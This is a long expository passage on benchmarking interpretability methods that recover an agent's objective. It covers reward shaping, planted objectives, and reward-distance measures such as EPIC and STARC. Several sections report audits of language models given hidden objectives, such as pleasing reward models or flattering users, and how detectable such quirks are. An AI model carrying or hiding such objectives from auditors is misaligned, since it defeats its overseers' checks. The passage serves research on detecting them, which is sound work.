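The obvious way to plant an objective is to train an agent on it. Suppose researchers train one agent on R₁ in the corridor and another on R₂, each with separate networks for its actor and its critic. After every step, a common training method adjusts the actor in proportion to how much better the step turned out than the critic expected:

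δ = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

With accurate critics, a step back from B to A gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 under R₁ and −4 + 0.9 × 9 − 6 = −1.9 under R₂. The two results match for every step and at every stage of training, because shaping lowers each value by exactly Φ(s). If the two actors start with the same weights and take the same steps, they therefore receive the same updates and end up identical. No method could then tell which actor was trained on which reward, except by luck. Real critics start out inaccurate, so real actors would differ, but nothing guarantees that the differences would reveal which reward each was trained on.

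*Q-learning* fixes more, because it trains a network to output a Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. After training on R₂, the outputs at B should be close to 6 for a step right and 4.1 for a step left. Researchers therefore know what the output layer should produce, at least in states the agent visited often. They still don't know how the earlier layers compute these values, or whether anything in those layers corresponds to a reward.

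The training reward also doesn't determine what an agent will pursue in new situations. Brown and Young trained 96 of their maze agents in two stages, usually with a different target object in each. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features they had learned to value in the first, even when those features played no part in the second reward. If the two targets shared a color or a shape, the agent learned to value the new target's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. In that case, reversing the order of the stages could considerably change the agent's final preferences. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same reward and prefer different objects, so a benchmark that labeled both with that reward would probably mislabel at least one of them.

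### Building in a place for the reward

Researchers can also design a network with a planner inside it. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, did this with *value iteration*, a standard planning algorithm. One part of their network turns a picture of the grid into a reward map with a number for each square. A planning module then repeats two calculations many times:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

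V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Each repetition carries information about reward one square further from its source. A final part reads the Q-values at the agent's square and picks a move. In the grid-world version, this is the only route from the picture to the move, so the network can't bypass its planner. All the parts learn together, in this case from examples of the best moves.

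This design fixes where the reward is and how the network uses it, but the network still has to learn the reward itself. Tamar and colleagues note that the learned rewards may not be the true ones. They can differ by potential shaping, for example. The module calculates each Q-value as a weighted sum of numbers from nearby squares, and the design allows more than one reward map. If a second map holds a potential Φ, a weight of γ on the square ahead and −1 on the agent's own square adds the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). After enough repetitions of this calculation, all the Q-values at a square have dropped by the same amount. If the final part of the network only compares these Q-values, it chooses the same moves, so the training examples don't favor a network without the extra map.

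To fix the numbers as well, researchers could write the reward map by hand, freeze it, and train only the rest of the network. They would still have to check that the other parts hadn't learned to compensate, for example by picking the move with the lowest Q-value.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control where in a network a capability develops, without designing a planner. The method blocks or reduces the updates that particular examples make to particular weights during training. Cloud and colleagues used it in a reinforcement learner to separate the modules responsible for different behaviors. A researcher could try to confine cheese-seeking to a few channels of the mouse's network this way. If that worked, they would know where to look but would still have to discover what the channels compute.

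All these networks learn their weights through training, which makes them more natural than networks written by hand, but their layout is artificial. The mouse's network has no reward map. A method that reads a reward map correctly when given its location has skipped finding it, which is the hardest part of the work on an ordinary agent.

### Writing the weights

Researchers can remove most of the uncertainty by setting the weights themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One of the programs calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network keeps 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one indicates whether the token is "x", and one holds the fraction. One layer computes the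 "x" indicator, and a later layer averages the indicators up to that point to get the fraction. An interpretability method is therefore wrong if it locates the fraction anywhere else.

The same approach can give R₁ and R₂ an answer key. Let x be 0 when the agent is at A and 1 when it is at B. These two small networks calculate a Q-value for each move:

| Network | Step right | Step left | Right minus left |
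|---|---|---|---|
| Written for R₁ | 9 + x | 8.1 | 0.9 + x |
| Written for R₂ | 9 − 3x | 8.1 − 4x | 0.9 + x |

A Boltzmann-rational agent needs only the difference between the Q-values to choose a move, so the two networks make the same moves, including mistakes, with the same probabilities. Their weights differ, and anyone can read them. We can be certain only of the numbers the key records. Calling them the Q-values of R₂ still assumes that we take stored numbers at face value, but here the designer can state that convention in advance.

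Writing larger networks by hand is tedious, but since 2026 language models have been able to do it. In Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, two language models wrote policies for three small environments. A rule such as "if the fuel is at least 3, go on" becomes a pair of units whose difference is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

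relu(f − 3 + 1) − relu(f − 3)

Here f is a whole number and relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. Another unit can combine several such conditions. Gross then used a model checker, a program that follows a policy through every state it can reach, to compute the probability that each policy meets a stated requirement. All 18 policies achieved the highest possible probability. This checks planted behavior far more thoroughly than running an agent a few hundred times. But the result depends only on the moves a network chooses, so it would be the same for both corridor networks.

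The drawback is that written networks look nothing like trained ones. Goworek and colleagues compared the weights of networks for Breakout:

| How the network was made | Weights other than zero | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) reports the same result for 20 unpublished families of puzzle games. When language models designed their own networks for these games, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the results programs in network form, so a method that finds the objective in such a network may simply be good at reading programs.

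Lehmann's results suggest that it is hard to write a network and then train it a little so that it looks more natural. When the weights were written into a fixed design, the first update from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, removed most of the network's success, and so did random noise of the same size. When he asked for weights that could withstand noise, two of three language models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. But PPO's first update to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger, and it still broke them.

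Written networks also work much better for tasks that a short program can do, such as moving a paddle under a ball, than for tasks like recognizing handwritten digits. When Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write a digit-recognition network, its attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same design. An agent that sees its world through a camera would probably need trained vision even if researchers wrote its planner.

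### Training a network to follow a known program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a compromise between writing a network's weights directly and training them. They start from a known program and decide which component of the network should carry out each step. During training, they replace a component's activations with those from another input, make the same replacement in the program, and penalize the network if the two outputs differ. The components learn their assigned roles, and the resulting weights look ordinary.

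A network meant to compute 3x + 2 can still give all the right answers and pass every patching test on its assigned component while other components do part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues therefore patch the unassigned components too, and penalize any change in the output. They made 86 transformers this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task. They trained the 16 main transformers until each passed all the patching tests on held-out inputs. The resulting weights were much closer to those of naturally trained networks than compiled weights are, and removing components also affected accuracy in ways more like those seen in natural networks.

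The models process text and don't act in an environment, but the same training could plant R₂ in a corridor agent. Suppose the program scores each move by adding its reward to 0.9 times the value of the next square. At A, the program for R₂ scores a step right as 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. Replacing the value of B with the value of A raises the score to 3.6 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.7. A program for R₁ also starts at 9, but the same replacement lowers its score to 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A network trained to match 11.7 after the replacement must value A at 3 more than B, as R₂ does, and not at 1 less, as R₁ does.

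Training on R₂ as a reward would not have pushed the actor to learn this. The network's training required it to treat a value moved from one square to another as the same value, which counts against the claim that it uses a different code for each square. But the assignment specifies only which component holds a value, not which pattern of activations inside that component does. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the training keeps the unassigned components constant only on inputs like those it used, so the answer key might not apply in a corridor with unfamiliar features.

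### What audits of language models count as the right answer

Researchers usually plant an objective in a large language model through ordinary training, then check answers against a written description of the objective they intended. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the automated graders used in training, and asked teams that didn't know the objective to find it. As Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Organism Lottery*, teams succeeded partly by examining *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into features people can interpret. A team that named the intended objective had found something real about the model, but the result doesn't establish that the model ranked possible replies by how much a grader would like them.

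AuditBench also uses descriptions to plant behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, by training on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behavior. With the best tool, which generates varied texts for the model to continue, the automated investigator found over 80% of the behaviors planted with documents. The tool helped much less with behaviors planted with conversations. Access to activations and other internal tools raised the investigator's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the document-trained models, but made almost no difference on models trained with conversations.

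One explanation for this gap is that the documents give the model a description of itself. A tool could find a representation of "this model flatters its users" in the activations without finding what makes the model flatter them. This is Chalmers's problem of telling beliefs from desires, and here the planting method may create the confusion. The model trained on conversations has the behavior without having been trained on the description, so it is a better test of methods for finding objectives.

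*Pando* (2026) has a more precise answer key. Its language models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model learns a randomly drawn *decision tree*, a set of branching rules, so the researchers know exactly which pieces of information should affect the answer. A tool that highlights the car's color when the tree uses only price and mileage is wrong. But a tree that checks price first can give the same answers as one that checks mileage first, so the key shows which inputs matter but not the order in which the network considers them. The benchmark gives up some realism for this precision, but its designers argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work on real models.

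### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether an interpretability method finds the same behavior equally easily when researchers plant it in different ways. They used 61 model organisms, built from two small language models with about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

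They used seven training methods. The first three were training on example conversations, training on invented documents, and training on pairs of replies in which one is preferred. The next three were the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they edited the preference data that the model's developers had originally used and reran that stage of training, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

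A stronger quirk might be easier to find regardless of how it was planted, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates on prompts that called for it. Apart from some slightly weaker cake models, every version had a rate within six percentage points of that of the version from the edited original training. On other prompts, the quirks appeared 0.14% of the time on average.

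They then tried four interpretability methods:

- *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- *Activation steering* adds the average difference in activations between the organism and the original model, and an investigator guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
- The *logit lens* translates activations in the middle of the network directly into likely words.
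- The *Jacobian lens* does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the quirk, and no simple rule explained them. The version planted through the edited original training was usually one of the two hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other methods varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models. Adding unrelated data made quirks harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in four. Results also changed when the researchers used new training data for the same quirk and method. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect, although the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk.

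The largest difference came from *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's replies. The researchers trained 96 students, always on a different base model from the teacher's. Most teachers were organisms, and the others were ordinary models told in the prompt to show the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirks of students taught by organisms about 2.5 times less often than those of the organisms themselves:

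| Model | Correct answers from activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the quirk | 41.1% |
| Distilled from an organism | 16.3% |
| … whose teacher learned from conversations | 28.9% |
| … whose teacher learned from documents | 21.7% |
| … whose teacher learned from preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant quirks often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. A student sees the quirk only among the teacher's ordinary replies, so it doesn't pick up those traces. If they are right, part of the 41.1% reflects how the quirk was taught rather than the quirk itself. They collected the activations for the oracles on prompts unrelated to the quirk, which fits this explanation, because a model has no obvious reason to represent submarines when the prompt is about something else.

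These experiments measure whether a method can detect a language model's quirk. A tendency to mention submarines isn't an objective that a planner uses to compare outcomes, and the researchers had no ground truth for how any model represented its quirk. The 16.3% therefore doesn't measure how often a method would recover a maze agent's reward. But the experiments do show that making two networks behave alike doesn't make their internals alike, and this applies to maze agents too. In Bayes' rule, the probability of finding a certain pattern in a network depends on its training as well as on what it pursues. A likelihood ratio estimated on mice trained directly to seek cheese may be wrong for mice that learned to seek it in some other way.

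Distillation could also provide a useful control for planning agents. Suppose a student learns from the action probabilities of a corridor agent that stores R₂'s values. An agent that stores R₁'s values would produce identical probabilities, so the student cannot learn from them which values its teacher stored. If a method still reports R₂ more often for students of R₂ teachers than for students of R₁ teachers, its reports must depend on something other than those probabilities.

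### Checking that a model organism is realistic

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for a valid model organism. It should show the planted behavior when it is supposed to and not otherwise, keep the original model's abilities, and produce natural outputs, which here include activations. To measure naturalness, they test whether a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and whether the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text reveals the planted behavior.

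All 11 earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured how often the planted behavior appeared, but none fully reported general chat ability. Wang and colleagues say that AuditBench, the Lottery and the audit by Marks and colleagues measured only the behavior. This slightly understates what AuditBench measured, because it also checked whether its models had become worse at following instructions.

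When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of *Pando*'s models on preference pairs, the new versions kept more of the original model's abilities and reasoned more naturally. Models whose general abilities improved most also tended to become more readable with the logit lens. Across 19 models from the Lottery, the logit lens's success similarly correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge, at 0.76. Damage from careless planting can therefore make a method look worse than it is, just as traces of the training data can make it look better.

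But being closer to the original model doesn't always make an organism easier to read. The researchers also planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens showed more of this bias in models with better medical knowledge, but it showed less of a bias based on the patient's gender in models with better chat ability. All these results are correlations, and Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are only proxies for realism, which developers could satisfy without making organisms more realistic.

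They recommend training on preferences instead of example answers, and then averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted

In one organism with a bias about the patient's age, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as common and brought the model closer to the original on the other measures. By 0.6, the bias was too weak. Averaging would be risky for a network whose internals have an answer key, because the key describes the weights before averaging. Researchers would have to repeat the patching tests afterward.

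A maze agent trained from scratch has no original model to compare with, but similar criteria apply. An agent with a planted objective of reaching cheese should follow the cheese when it moves and ignore it when the planted rule requires that. It should navigate as well as other agents, and its activations should fall in the same range as theirs. Researchers would also need evidence that the network represents the objective in the way the answer key specifies, which these criteria don't cover.

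Even a realistic model organism may be easier to interpret than a model with no planted behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviors that language models had developed without anyone planting them. For example, one model misread a function that produces random numbers because its inputs had misleading names, and it almost stopped making the mistake when the researchers renamed them. The researchers asked another language model to predict whether such changes to a prompt would change the behavior. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors, but none of them improved these predictions.

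The comparison isn't entirely fair to the tools. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden quirk, and the predictor could learn a lot from the conversation alone. The researchers also excluded steering and patching, because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but one tool's outputs identified the feature as the cause of the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A method for recovering objectives would have to show that causal connection, since an objective is supposed to explain why an agent acts as it does.

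## Scoring a recovered objective by behavior or by representation

If researchers build R₂ into a corridor agent and a method reports R₁, that answer correctly predicts every move the agent will make but is the wrong reward. Whether a benchmark should accept it depends on whether the benchmark measures behavior or representation.

### Regret

The simplest behavioral score measures how much someone would lose by acting on the recovered objective. Let R be the planted reward, R̂ the recovered one, and J(π) the expected return of policy π under R, averaged over starting states. If π* is the best policy for R and π̂ is the best policy for R̂, the *regret* is

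regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

Dividing the regret by the difference between the highest and lowest possible J gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the planted reward is R₁, which pays 10 for entering G, and the agent is equally likely to start at A or B. The best policy has an average return of 9.5 and the worst has 0. A method that reports either R₂ or R₃ ("move right") has a regret of 0, because both lead to the same moves as R₁.

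*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why scoring a recovered reward by regret is too lenient. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes, and the recovered reward swaps the second and third. An agent that can reach the best outcome will still choose it, so the regret is 0. If that outcome later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose the user's worst outcome.

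Regret also depends on how well an agent can optimize the recovered reward. Gleave and colleagues tested two rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning in a task where a point must get around a wall. The policies trained alongside these rewards had average returns of −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about as good as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the inferred rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, a failure that testing only the original policies would not have revealed.

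### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly, without training an agent. Their measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The adjusted reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

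Shaping changes the averages by exactly enough to cancel its own effect on the reward. The distance between two rewards then depends on the correlation ρ between their adjusted versions over a chosen set of steps:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It ranges from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change it.

In the corridor, with all three squares equally likely as the random next state, the calculation gives:

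| | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for leaving A | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| Average reward for leaving B | 3.33 | 0.53 |
| Average reward for leaving G | 0 | 1.20 |
| Adjusted reward, A to B | −2.33 | −2.33 |
| Adjusted reward, B to G | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Adjusted reward, B to A | −2.33 | −2.33 |
| Adjusted reward, A into the wall | −2.33 | −2.33 |

The adjusted rewards are identical, so R₁ and R₂ have an EPIC distance of 0. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to treat rewards as the same when they always lead to the same best policies.

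The distance from R₁ to R₃ is 0.46 over the four steps in the table, although their regret is 0. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid where the shortest path runs beside a cliff. The same path is optimal under two rewards when every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent can slip, a safer route is better under one of the rewards.

EPIC also separates R₁ from R₄, which adds a penalty for jumping directly from A to G. That jump is impossible in the corridor, but EPIC includes it in the average for leaving A, which gives a distance of 0.67. Gleave and colleagues count impossible steps deliberately, because those steps may be possible in other environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward may have inaccurate values for steps outside its training data. A recovered objective could therefore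 score poorly because of its values for steps that don't matter.

The estimated distance also depends on which steps are used to compute the correlation. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. When they sampled steps from an expert's runs, which never went near that spot, the estimated distance was 0.00005, the same as when comparing the true reward with itself. When they mixed expert runs with random ones, it was 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4.

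### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures that also ignore S′-redistribution, the reshuffling of reward among an action's possible results. One version replaces each reward with the advantages it gives to a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)] − V_π(s)

It then divides these numbers by their overall size, ‖c(R)‖, so that scaling a reward has no effect, and measures the remaining distance:

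STARC distance = ½ ‖c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖‖

For a policy that always steps right, R₁, R₂ and R₄ all give advantages of −0.9 for the wrong move at A, −1.9 for the wrong move at B, and 0 for stepping right, so the distance between any two of them is 0. R₃ gives −1.19 and −0.29 for the wrong moves, so its distance from R₁ is 0.43.

Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. R₁ and R₃ rank some policies differently. For example, an agent that walks into the wall at A forever but steps right from B has an average return of 5 under R₁ and −4.5 under R₃. An agent that walks back and forth between A and B has an average return of 0 under both. Someone who used R₃ to choose between these agents would wrongly pick the second.

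This kind of mistake defines a stricter form of regret. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another because the recovered reward rates the second at least as highly. Let W be the largest loss that any such switch could cause under the planted reward, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst returns. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a given environment, there are positive constants L and U such that

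L × distance ≤ W ≤ U × distance

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the advantage-based version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the regret of optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be very noisy. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 (these figures omit the ½, so the maximum is 2), although the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second target and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but 0.90 alone would have looked like a serious error. A benchmark that uses STARC should therefore report the estimate for a shaped copy of the planted reward as a baseline.

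A more refined measure of this kind won't distinguish R₁ from R₂. Skalse and Abate prove that any distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this form is 0 between two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

EPIC and STARC scores are also unreliable if the label is wrong. A method that correctly reports that a mouse seeks the corner will score badly if the label is "reach the cheese", the objective the researchers meant to train. The researchers can catch this error by moving the cheese away from the corner and checking whether the mouse's behavior matches the report.

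### Scores for what a network represents

To score a recovered objective by representation, researchers need to know how the network actually represents its objective. They can know this if they wrote the network or trained it to follow a known program. They could measure at least three things, and a method can score well on each for the wrong reason.

#### Predicting the effects of swaps

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the program's.

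Suppose a corridor network scores each move by adding the reward to 0.9 times the value of the next square, and stores R₁'s numbers. A method claims that the network runs the same program with R₂'s numbers. To test the claim, a researcher replaces the value that the network uses for one move's next square with the value of another square, and records which move the network chooses. There are eight such swaps:

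| Swaps | Program with R₁ | Program with R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| At A, value of B replaced by value of A | Tie (8.1 each) | Right (11.7 against 8.1) |
| At A, value of A replaced by value of B | Tie (9 each) | Right (9 against 5.4) |
| At A, value of B replaced by value of G | Wall | Wall |
| The other five | Right | Right |

If the network breaks ties by stepping right, it matches the R₂ program on all eight swaps, so the wrong objective gets a perfect score. Comparing the network's scores for the moves, rather than only its chosen move, would reveal the error, but a researcher must first know how to read those scores.

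Swaps have this weakness partly because they use only values that the network produces on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that this is a weaker test than requiring the match to hold for arbitrary internal states. Setting B to 6 would distinguish the two programs, but no input makes this network produce a 6.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an explanation's errors are concentrated in one kind of input. An explanation with 95% accuracy might be wrong about every maze in which the cheese is behind the mouse. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for the sets of inputs on which an explanation holds for every swap.

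Sutter and colleagues got high scores even on untrained networks by using a flexible alignment map, so a benchmark should also run each method on untrained networks and report that score alongside the main one.

#### Correlation with internal values

A second score compares the recovered objective's value for each state with a number h(s) read from the network:

score = correlation between V̂(s) and h(s) over all states s

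In a corridor with five squares before the goal, R₁ gives the squares values of 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. These values have a correlation of −0.998 with the number of steps to the goal. A network that tracked only its position would therefore match the values almost perfectly, up to a change of sign, even though it did not represent value.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that a related comparison can be misleading in two-layer linear networks whose function is fully known. They used one network's hidden activations to predict another's. On average, predictions were only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function. Accuracy depended more on whether the first network's hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to its task, because the prediction could use that information too.

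*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar when they preserve the same information about the input. This definition can't separate R₁ from R₂ either, because two networks that both record the agent's square are similar even if one uses R₁'s values and the other uses R₂'s.

#### Overlap with known components

The third score checks whether a method found the right parts of the network:

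overlap = components in both the answer and the key ÷ components in either

Dividing by all the components in either list prevents a method from scoring well by listing everything. If the key has 4 components and a method lists all 20 in the network, the overlap is 0.2. But the component that stores the value of B may be in the same place whether that value is 10 or 6, so a method can find every component and still report the wrong reward. A method can also lose points for a valid answer, since Méloux and colleagues found many circuits in one network that pass the same tests.

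### The case for scoring only behavior

Mistaking R₂ for R₁ is the kind of ambiguity Skalse and colleagues call harmless if the corridor agent will be used as it is. Behavioral scores also have a clear practical meaning, because a small STARC distance limits how much anyone can lose by relying on the recovered reward. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for a network's interchange intervention accuracy.

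Another problem is that many representations can produce the same behavior. Braun and colleagues derived every way that a two-layer linear network can achieve the lowest possible error on its training data. They found that the hidden activations could take almost any form, and chose weights that arranged them in the shape of an elephant. They then changed a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

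An answer key describes one particular network, and a good method should handle whatever form that network's representation takes. A benchmark would be unfair if it required every network with a given objective to have the same activations, but an answer key for one network doesn't require this.

But Braun and colleagues also found that, among linear networks that fit the training data, those least affected by random changes to their weights all had the same pattern of similarities between their activations for different inputs. If ordinary training favors such networks, their representations may vary less in practice than the elephant example suggests.

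### When equivalent agents stop behaving alike

Behavioral tests can't cover every situation, and Mirage shows how much they can miss. This is the usual argument for also scoring representation, but it is mainly a reason to test more widely or to compare reward functions directly. R₁ and R₂ would still be at distance 0 however many situations the benchmark covered. Scoring the difference between them makes sense only if someone might change the agent so that the difference matters.

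#### A changed discount

One such change is to the discount, as the earlier example with a potential of 200 at B showed. If the potential at B is −200 instead, stepping from A to B gives a reward of −180 and stepping back gives 200. The round trip is worth −180 + 0.9 × 200 = 0 at a discount of 0.9 but −180 + 0.99 × 200 = 18 at a discount of 0.99, so an agent using 0.99 walks back and forth forever. The STARC distance from R₁ rises from 0 to 0.97.

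Skalse and Abate prove that, if actions have some effect on what happens next, even a tiny change to the discount can put two equivalent rewards at the maximum distance of 1. Such extreme cases need large potentials. R₂, whose potential at B is only 4, still makes the same moves optimal at a discount of 0.99, and its distance from R₁ is 0.15. Changing the discount also affects only agents that store rewards and use them to plan again.

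#### Further training

Further training is a more realistic case. Take two Q-learning agents that store the correct Q-values for R₁ and R₂, and train both on R₁. After each step, the stored number moves part of the way toward a target:

target = R₁(s, a, s′) + 0.9 × the largest Q-value at s′

Both agents have stored a value of 9 for stepping right from A, and both take that step. The first agent's target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its value doesn't change. The second agent's target is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the update moves its value halfway to the target, the value falls to 7.2, which is below the 8.1 it has stored for walking into the wall. The two agents behaved identically until this update, but now the second walks into the wall.

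The second agent would recover with enough training, as its values approached those of R₁. In a real network, updating one Q-value would also change others, so the effect could be larger or smaller. But anyone who knew which values each agent stored could have predicted which one would go wrong.

#### Changes to the weights

Braun and colleagues found in experiments that networks with identical outputs can react differently to a change. They trained eight networks to recognize digits and made copies with different weights but the same outputs. Some copies had extra hidden units whose outgoing weights were zero, so the units had no effect. When they added random noise to all the weights, the error of these copies rose faster than that of the originals, probably because the noise connected the extra units to the output.

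This shows that networks that behave alike can behave differently after someone modifies them. It is weaker evidence about objectives, because two networks that both store R₁'s values could differ in the same way. A closer test would be to take agents that behave alike but store the values of either R₁ or R₂, train them further on the same reward, and see whether they diverge as their answer keys predict.

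### A forced-choice test

A benchmark could test directly whether a method can distinguish objectives that behavior can't. The following design is an illustration, not a published benchmark.

For each of 40 networks, the researchers flip a coin to decide whether to plant R₁ or R₂. They use a construction that fixes the stored values, because training an actor on either reward may produce the same network. They then check that all 40 networks assign each move nearly the same probability at every square, and replace any that don't with another network for the same reward. The method receives the networks without labels and must identify which reward each one represents.

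A method that guesses will be right about 20 times. Its chance of getting at least k right is

P(at least k) = [C(40, k) + C(40, k + 1) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks out of 40. This is 7.7% for 25 correct answers and 4.0% for 26, so a method needs at least 26 to reject guessing at the one-sided 5% level. A method that is really right 75% of the time would pass about 95% of the time. One that is right 60% of the time would pass only about 32% of the time, so failing the test doesn't show that a method has no ability at all.

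#### Ruling out shortcuts

The method must not be able to succeed by detecting something other than the stored values. One precaution is to give another guesser only the networks' action probabilities. If it also gets 26 right, the researchers haven't matched the networks' behavior closely enough.

Another possible clue is the size of the weights. In ReLU networks, researchers can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. Doing this at random would make the size of individual weights a poor clue. If one unit holds the values of both A and B, this rescaling would still leave B's value above A's in an R₁ network and below it in an R₂ network.

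The researchers should also plant the rewards in several ways, because Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily a method detects a quirk depends on how researchers planted it. Suppose 10 of the 40 networks have hand-written weights and the other 30 come from three kinds of training. A method could pass with exactly 26 correct by getting all 10 hand-written networks and 16 of the trained ones right, even though its results on the trained networks would be close to chance.

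The benchmark should therefore report a separate result for each way of planting the reward. With only 10 networks for each way, a method must get 9 right before we can reject the hypothesis that it is guessing, so 40 for each would be much better.

#### Allowing "cannot tell"

Some networks, such as students distilled from the action probabilities of R₁ and R₂ agents, contain no information about which reward the researchers used. The benchmark should include some of these students, with "cannot tell" as the only correct answer. A method that confidently names a reward for every student is unreliable even if it does well on the other networks.

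Methods should also be allowed to respond "cannot tell" for the 40 main networks. The benchmark should report how often a method answers and how often those answers are right. If it left out how often the method answers, a method could look excellent by answering only in the easiest cases. A method that answers for only 20 networks needs at least 15 correct answers to reject the hypothesis that it is guessing at the 5% level.

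Passing the test would show that a method can tell which values a network stores, provided we take the stored numbers literally. The researchers could then continue training the networks on R₁ and check whether those the method labeled R₂ are more likely to start walking into the wall. If they are, the label would predict a difference in behavior that someone might care about.

### Combining or separating the scores

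| What the benchmark scores | What earns a high score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | An objective that recommends the same policies, or ranks them in the same order | Which of several equivalent objectives the network represents, and how it may respond to further training or edits |
| Representation only | An objective that matches the answer key for the network's internals | Whether an error has any practical effect, and whether the objective predicts behavior in new situations |
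| Both, reported separately | A good result on either score, with the other still visible | Anything that neither test covers; it also gives no single ranking of methods |

It is best to report the behavior and representation scores separately when the benchmark has ground truth for the agent's internals. Suppose one method always reports a reward equivalent to the planted one but does no better than chance on the forced-choice test, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it scores 1 for behavior and 0.5 for representation. Another method always identifies the stored values but makes mistakes about rewards elsewhere in the environment, so it scores 1 for representation and 0.5 for behavior. Both average 0.75, but the first is more useful for predicting what an unmodified agent will do, and the second may be more useful for retraining it.

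When researchers plant an objective through ordinary training and have no independent knowledge of the model's internals, they should leave the representational score blank rather than base it on what they meant to plant.
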